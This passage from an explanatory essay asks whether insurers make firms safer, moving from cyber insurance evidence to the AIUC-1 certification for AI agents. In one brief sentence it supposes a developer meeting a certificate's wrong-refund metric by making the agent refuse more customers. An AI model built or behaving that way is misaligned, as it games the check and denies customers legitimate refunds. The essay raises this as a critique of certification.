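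With 500 retailers at each price, the insurer would expect about 250 claims in one group and 500 in the other, and one year of claims would show whether the price difference was justified. With ten retailers at each price, it would expect five claims in one group and ten in the other. If the two groups were equally risky and had 15 claims between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least five claims about 30% of the time.

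## Do premiums make insured firms safer?

The retailer's insurer could offer to cut the $20,000 premium if staff approve large refunds before the agent issues them. This offer will change what the retailer does only under three conditions. The insurer must be able to check whether staff approve the refunds. It must know that approvals reduce losses, or it can't tell how big a discount it can afford. And the discount must be worth more to the retailer than the approvals cost.

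Optimists think insurers can often meet these conditions. The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in a 2012 paper, which the Cato Institute published in shortened form, that government regulators have no general advantage in information and aren't paid for performance. Insurers collect large databases of claims and have to compete for customers, as a review of the paper in Jotwell points out. Rune Kvist of AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk".

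### What a $900 discount can buy

The small size of a typical discount weakens this argument. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) uses a price from a Californian filing, under which an information company with revenue of $40 million would pay $3,630 a year for $1 million of data breach cover. The underwriter could take off up to 25%, or $908, for good security.

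Panda and colleagues put the cost of operating a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic, at $2,960. If that is a yearly cost, the largest discount covers less than a third of it, leaving the company to pay $2,052. Companies that value a firewall at more than $2,960 would have one anyway, so the discount would change only the decisions of those that value it at between $2,052 and $2,960. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, compare such discounts to cheap cinema tickets for students, which don't persuade anyone to go to university.

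Insurance also weakens a company's reason to buy a firewall. Panda and colleagues use a 1.5% yearly chance of a breach, a loss of $170,000 and a firewall that cuts the chance by 80%. The firewall then lowers the expected yearly loss from $2,550 to $510. An uninsured company keeps the whole $2,040 saving, while a fully insured one gains only a premium discount of at most $908. With a $25,000 deductible, the insured company would gain another $300 from the firewall.

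These figures probably understate the value of a firewall, because $170,000 is the median loss and a few very large losses raise the average. If the average were above about $247,000, the firewall would pay for itself. A company also bears some losses that no policy covers, such as customers who leave. Still, the comparison shows that an insurer has to make a company more careful than it would have been without insurance before it can say that it prevents losses, because matching that level of care only offsets moral hazard.

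An insurer could have a reason to pay for more security than a company would buy for itself. One customer's firewall may stop an infection from reaching the insurer's other customers, and the insurer benefits from the protection of all of them. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's, and none mentioned this reason.

### Would an applicant lie?

Insurers also base most of the discounts on what applicants say about themselves. Of nine British underwriters whom Panda and colleagues interviewed, eight used forms that applicants filled in themselves, seven telephoned the applicant, three used outside audits, and only one sent auditors to the site. A security audit costs $5,000 to $100,000, more than the $3,630 premium.

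An insurer can save money by auditing only after a claim, and refusing to pay if the customer lied. Panda and colleagues modelled this as a game. Some applicants have the safeguard and some don't, but all of them can claim the discount. After a breach, the insurer decides whether to audit. If the loss is l and an audit costs a, the insurer does best never to audit when the share of applicants who really have the safeguard is above

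(l − a) / l

With a $170,000 loss, this threshold is 97% for a $5,000 audit and 41% for a $100,000 audit. If half of all applicants have the safeguard, the insurer never checks when an audit costs $100,000, so every applicant without the safeguard falsely claims the discount. Only about 6% of them do so when an audit costs $5,000, because the insurer then audits some claims at random. For the 25% discount, auditing about 36% of claims would make lying unprofitable, and a smaller share would be enough if companies dislike risk.

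Insurers seem to have audited far less than that. Panda and colleagues knew of only one insurer, Columbia Casualty, that had refused a cyber claim because the customer's security fell short of what it had promised. Columbia Casualty said that the customer, the healthcare group Cottage Health, had used default settings and outdated software. Other refusals may have ended in private settlements. Woods and Moore report a widespread view that Cottage Health should have negotiated the security terms out of its contract, which suggests that most customers expected insurers to pay even when security was poor.

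### Refusing to insure

A firm that doesn't meet a condition of cover could lose the whole policy, not just a discount worth a quarter of the premium. If a client will sign a $200,000 contract only with insured suppliers, a supplier will spend $2,960 on a firewall to stay insured. The insurer also needs to know less to require a firewall than to set a fair discount for one. It only has to be fairly sure that the reduction in losses is worthwhile, without knowing how large it is.

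But a rival insurer can drop the condition. According to Woods and Moore, brokers sent applicants to the insurers with the easiest application process. A broker usually earns a percentage of the premium, so it gains more by negotiating broad cover with few obligations than by negotiating a lower price with many. Woods and Moore wrote in 2019, before ransomware losses made most large insurers stricter at about the same time. Their evidence therefore describes a soft market better than a hard one, though the market has been soft again since 2023.

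Payment card companies avoided this competition by writing one security standard for every shop that takes cards. Woods and Moore think insurers that did the same would probably break competition law. Even the card standard had limited success. After nearly every well-known theft of card data, investigators found that the victim had not been complying. That is weak evidence that compliance would have prevented the thefts, because nobody inspected the shops that had no theft, and many of them may have been breaking the same rules.

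Strict conditions can also reduce payments without reducing harm. Some security companies offer product warranties that compensate customers after certain attacks. Woods and Wolff found that these warranties impose much heavier duties on customers than cyber insurance policies do. One warranty, worth up to $5 million, required the customer to complete health checks and fix any problems found. A salesperson for one such company proudly told one of the researchers at a security conference that it had never paid a claim. The researchers thought it implausible that none of the company's customers had ever had an incident.

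### Free advice that few customers take

Insurers also offer training, network scans and expert advice, often at no extra charge. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, Talesh studied these services through interviews, observation and industry documents. Several interviewees said that few customers used them, and more than one risk manager put the share below 10%. These are industry estimates, not counts, but they come from both sellers and buyers of the services.

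One reason is cost. A security expert told Talesh that nobody can fit $120,000 of protection into a $20,000 premium, so customers get something cheap and generic. Some customers also feared that an insurer would use scan results to refuse a later claim. This fear makes safeguards harder for insurers to observe, because the customers with the most to hide have the most reason to decline a scan. Former underwriters described the services as marketing, and Talesh calls insurers "symbolic" regulators that look effective without improving security.

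Underwriters also knew little about which safeguards worked. The underwriters Woods and Moore interviewed gave discounts for a company's overall security but could not put a number on any one measure. Makers of security products had not shown that their products reduce losses the way fire doors do.

Those who sold and bought services after an attack thought that these worked much better. All nine underwriters said that the services reduced losses, and customers told Talesh that they valued having a lawyer to call at once. The insurer pays for the lawyers and technicians and also for much of the damage, so it gains directly when they work quickly. But its interests can differ from the customer's. For example, a frank public statement may lower a fine that the insurer would pay but damage the customer's reputation, which the insurer doesn't cover.

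### Do insured ransoms encourage attackers?

Kidnap insurance pays ransoms for people who travel to dangerous places. *The Dark Side of Insurance* reports that some commentators think it causes more kidnapping, since kidnappers find it easier to collect from insured victims. More kidnapping then leads more people to buy insurance. Insurers profit from this cycle, so they have little reason to end it.

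The same reasoning applies to ransomware. Suppose 30% of uninsured victims pay and the average ransom is $200,000, so a gang earns $60,000 on average per successful attack. If insurance raises these figures to 50% and $300,000, the gang earns $150,000, and attacks that were not worth the effort become profitable. Gangs may not know who is insured until they are inside a network, so uninsured companies suffer more attacks too.

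Ransom payments encourage more attacks, and no single insurer can solve this by refusing to pay. If a ransom costs $300,000 and rebuilding the victim's systems would cost the insurer $1 million, paying saves the insurer $700,000. The extra attacks will mostly hit other insurers' customers. An insurer can exclude ransoms from its coverage, and Woods and Moore note that almost half of the policies in one study did. But a company that has lost its files may still pay from its own funds.

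The argument that insurance raises ransom payments is sound, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Comparing ransoms paid by insured and uninsured victims would exaggerate it, because large companies buy more insurance and would face larger demands even without it. Insurers can also reduce payments by requiring backups, since a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay.

### Evidence that insurers reduce losses

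The best evidence in insurers' favour comes from network scans. Woods and Wolff describe an insurance technology company that scanned its customers' networks from outside and warned them about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were exploiting. It reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. The company could see the weaknesses and knew that attackers used them, and many cost little to fix. The warnings therefore met all three conditions, although customers benefited by avoiding attacks, not by paying lower premiums.

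Insuring only safer companies could produce a fall of the same size. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies. Half are careful and have a 1% chance of an attack each year, and half are careless and have a 5% chance. The insurer expects 30 claims a year, or 3 per 100 policies. If it stops insuring the careless half, it expects 5 claims from 500 policies, or 1 per 100. Its claim rate has fallen by 67%, but the 1,000 companies can still expect 30 attacks a year. A fall is also more likely after an unusually bad start. But ransomware was getting worse across the market in 2020, so a 65% drop was impressive. The warnings probably helped, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

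One cyber insurer found in its claims data that customers using Google Workspace, a set of online office programs, had the fewest incidents. Google may have protected them well, but they may also have been younger companies with fewer old servers of their own. In that case, a company that switched to Google and kept its old servers would benefit much less.

Large gaps between insurers' loss ratios are even harder to interpret. By the calculation used earlier for AIG and Chubb, AXA paid about 75% of its American cyber premiums in claims from 2018 to 2022, while Hartford Fire paid about 20%. Hartford Fire may have made its customers safer, chosen safer ones or charged more for the same risk. An insurer that pays $50 in claims per policy has a loss ratio of 50% if it charges $100 and 20% if it charges $250.

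Insurers could separate these explanations with data they already have. When an insurer starts to require a safeguard at renewal, customers that renew in January must adopt it months before those that renew in July. If the January group has fewer attacks in the spring than the July group, the safeguard probably works. The insurer would have to keep counting attacks on companies that left because of the new rule, or selection would distort the result again.

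### Anaesthesia and crash tests

In two older cases, insurers' data and money seem to have saved lives. In the Closed Claims Project, researchers pooled records of closed malpractice claims against American anaesthetists. Trout and colleagues write that the resulting best practices helped sharply reduce deaths and made insurance easier to get. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have shaped car design for decades, according to CSIS.

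Neither case depended mainly on a discount. Anaesthetists could read the pooled claims to learn how patients came to harm, then change their practice. Car buyers could compare crash ratings, so a manufacturer could lose sales by ignoring them. In both cases the industry shared what it learned, so its members knew what worked. A single insurer that discovers a useful safeguard has less reason to tell its rivals.

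Much else changed over the same years. Hospitals bought devices that continuously measure a patient's oxygen and breathing, and anaesthetists got better drugs and training. Governments required seat belts and airbags, enforced drink-driving laws and improved roads. Closed claims don't show how much the project contributed, because they record how patients were harmed but not how many operations went well. The insurers' work probably helped, especially by identifying which failures to prevent, but we can't attribute the whole fall in deaths to it.

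### Applying the conditions to AI agents

AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, combines safeguards with tests. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability. Accountability covers audit trails, logging and human oversight, according to arc42's *AIUC-1*. AIUC runs thousands of hostile scenarios against an agent and repeats its tests every quarter. An accredited firm such as Schellman collects the audit evidence. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use standards like this to judge applicants, or even require applicants to meet them.

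The safeguards that an insurer might ask of the retailer differ in how well they meet the conditions:

| Safeguard | Can the insurer observe it? | Does it reduce losses? | Cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software limit of $500 per refund | Yes, in the settings and logs | Yes, it caps each wrong refund | Small, unless many customers are owed more |
| Staff approval of large refunds | Partly; a log records the approval but not how carefully anyone read the case | Probably, by an unknown amount | Staff time |
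| Complete activity logs | Yes | Not directly | Storage and privacy protection |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Yes, if it names the agent and version | Unknown | Audit fees and staff time |

The $500 limit meets the conditions best, so an insurer could reasonably make it a condition of cover.

Staff approval could also pay for itself. Suppose staff check the riskiest 2% of the retailer's 50,000 complaints, at $3 each, and prevent half of the retailer's expected loss. The checks cost $3,000, and with the usual loadings the fair premium falls from $20,000 to $10,000, so the retailer saves $7,000 overall. Checking every complaint would cost $150,000, more than seven times the original premium. Agents may therefore offer better opportunities for discounts than the firewall did, but only if approvals prevent that much of the loss, and the 50% is only an assumption.

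Logs make it cheaper to catch a false answer. The retailer's average claim is $20,000. If an investigation costs $15,000, the model by Panda and colleagues implies that the insurer should never investigate when more than 25% of its customers are honest. If complete logs cut the cost to $200, that threshold rises to 99%, and customers would have good reason to expect a check.

### When a certificate becomes paperwork

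CSIS says insurers currently can't tell whether their customers have the AI controls they claim. It notes that Beazley's underwriters now ask about AI governance as a condition of cover. These questions could repeat the weakness of the cyber forms, where a company could earn a discount for a written policy that few of its staff followed.

An AIUC-1 certificate is better evidence than a form because someone has tested the agent. But Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. A company could certify a restricted version and sell one with wider permissions. In some areas that depend on judgement, a company can also meet a requirement with documents alone.

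The seller also chooses its auditor. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists five other firms that do the same work, so a strict auditor may lose customers to a lenient one. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

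AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own business. This incentive is weaker for a seller that earns commission while another company pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* cites media reports that AIUC is in that position, with a partner insurer issuing the policies. AIUC would still suffer if its partner left because of bad results, but that could take several years. The partner insurer has a more immediate reason to check that the tests are strict.

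Even an honest certifier can lead companies to work on the wrong things. Woods and Moore warn that companies may try to improve a security score instead of their security, particularly if the score covers what is easy to measure. If a certificate required a low rate of wrong refunds in tests, a developer could meet it by making the agent refuse more customers. CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers, which would remove the conflict of interest over selling insurance, but developers could still aim for the certificate instead of safety.

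No insurer has published evidence that AIUC-1, audits, narrower permissions or required logging have reduced claims caused by AI agents. The market is very young. BriefGlance's *AI Gets a Safety Net* (2026) reports that the voice company ElevenLabs announced its insurance for agents only in February 2026. Even a fast-growing insurer would have few claims to compare by the end of that year.

AI agents allow a better experiment than cyber insurers had. A firewall protects a company's whole network, so an insurer can't compare protected and unprotected parts of the same company. The retailer could randomly assign each complaint to an agent with an extra safeguard or one without it, which would rule out selection. But it expects only ten harmful failures a year. If the safeguard halved the failure rate, the retailer would see about five failures without it and two or three with it, too few to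 tell whether it worked. Across 100 such retailers, an insurer would expect about 500 and 250, and could then base the discount on the failures the safeguard had prevented.
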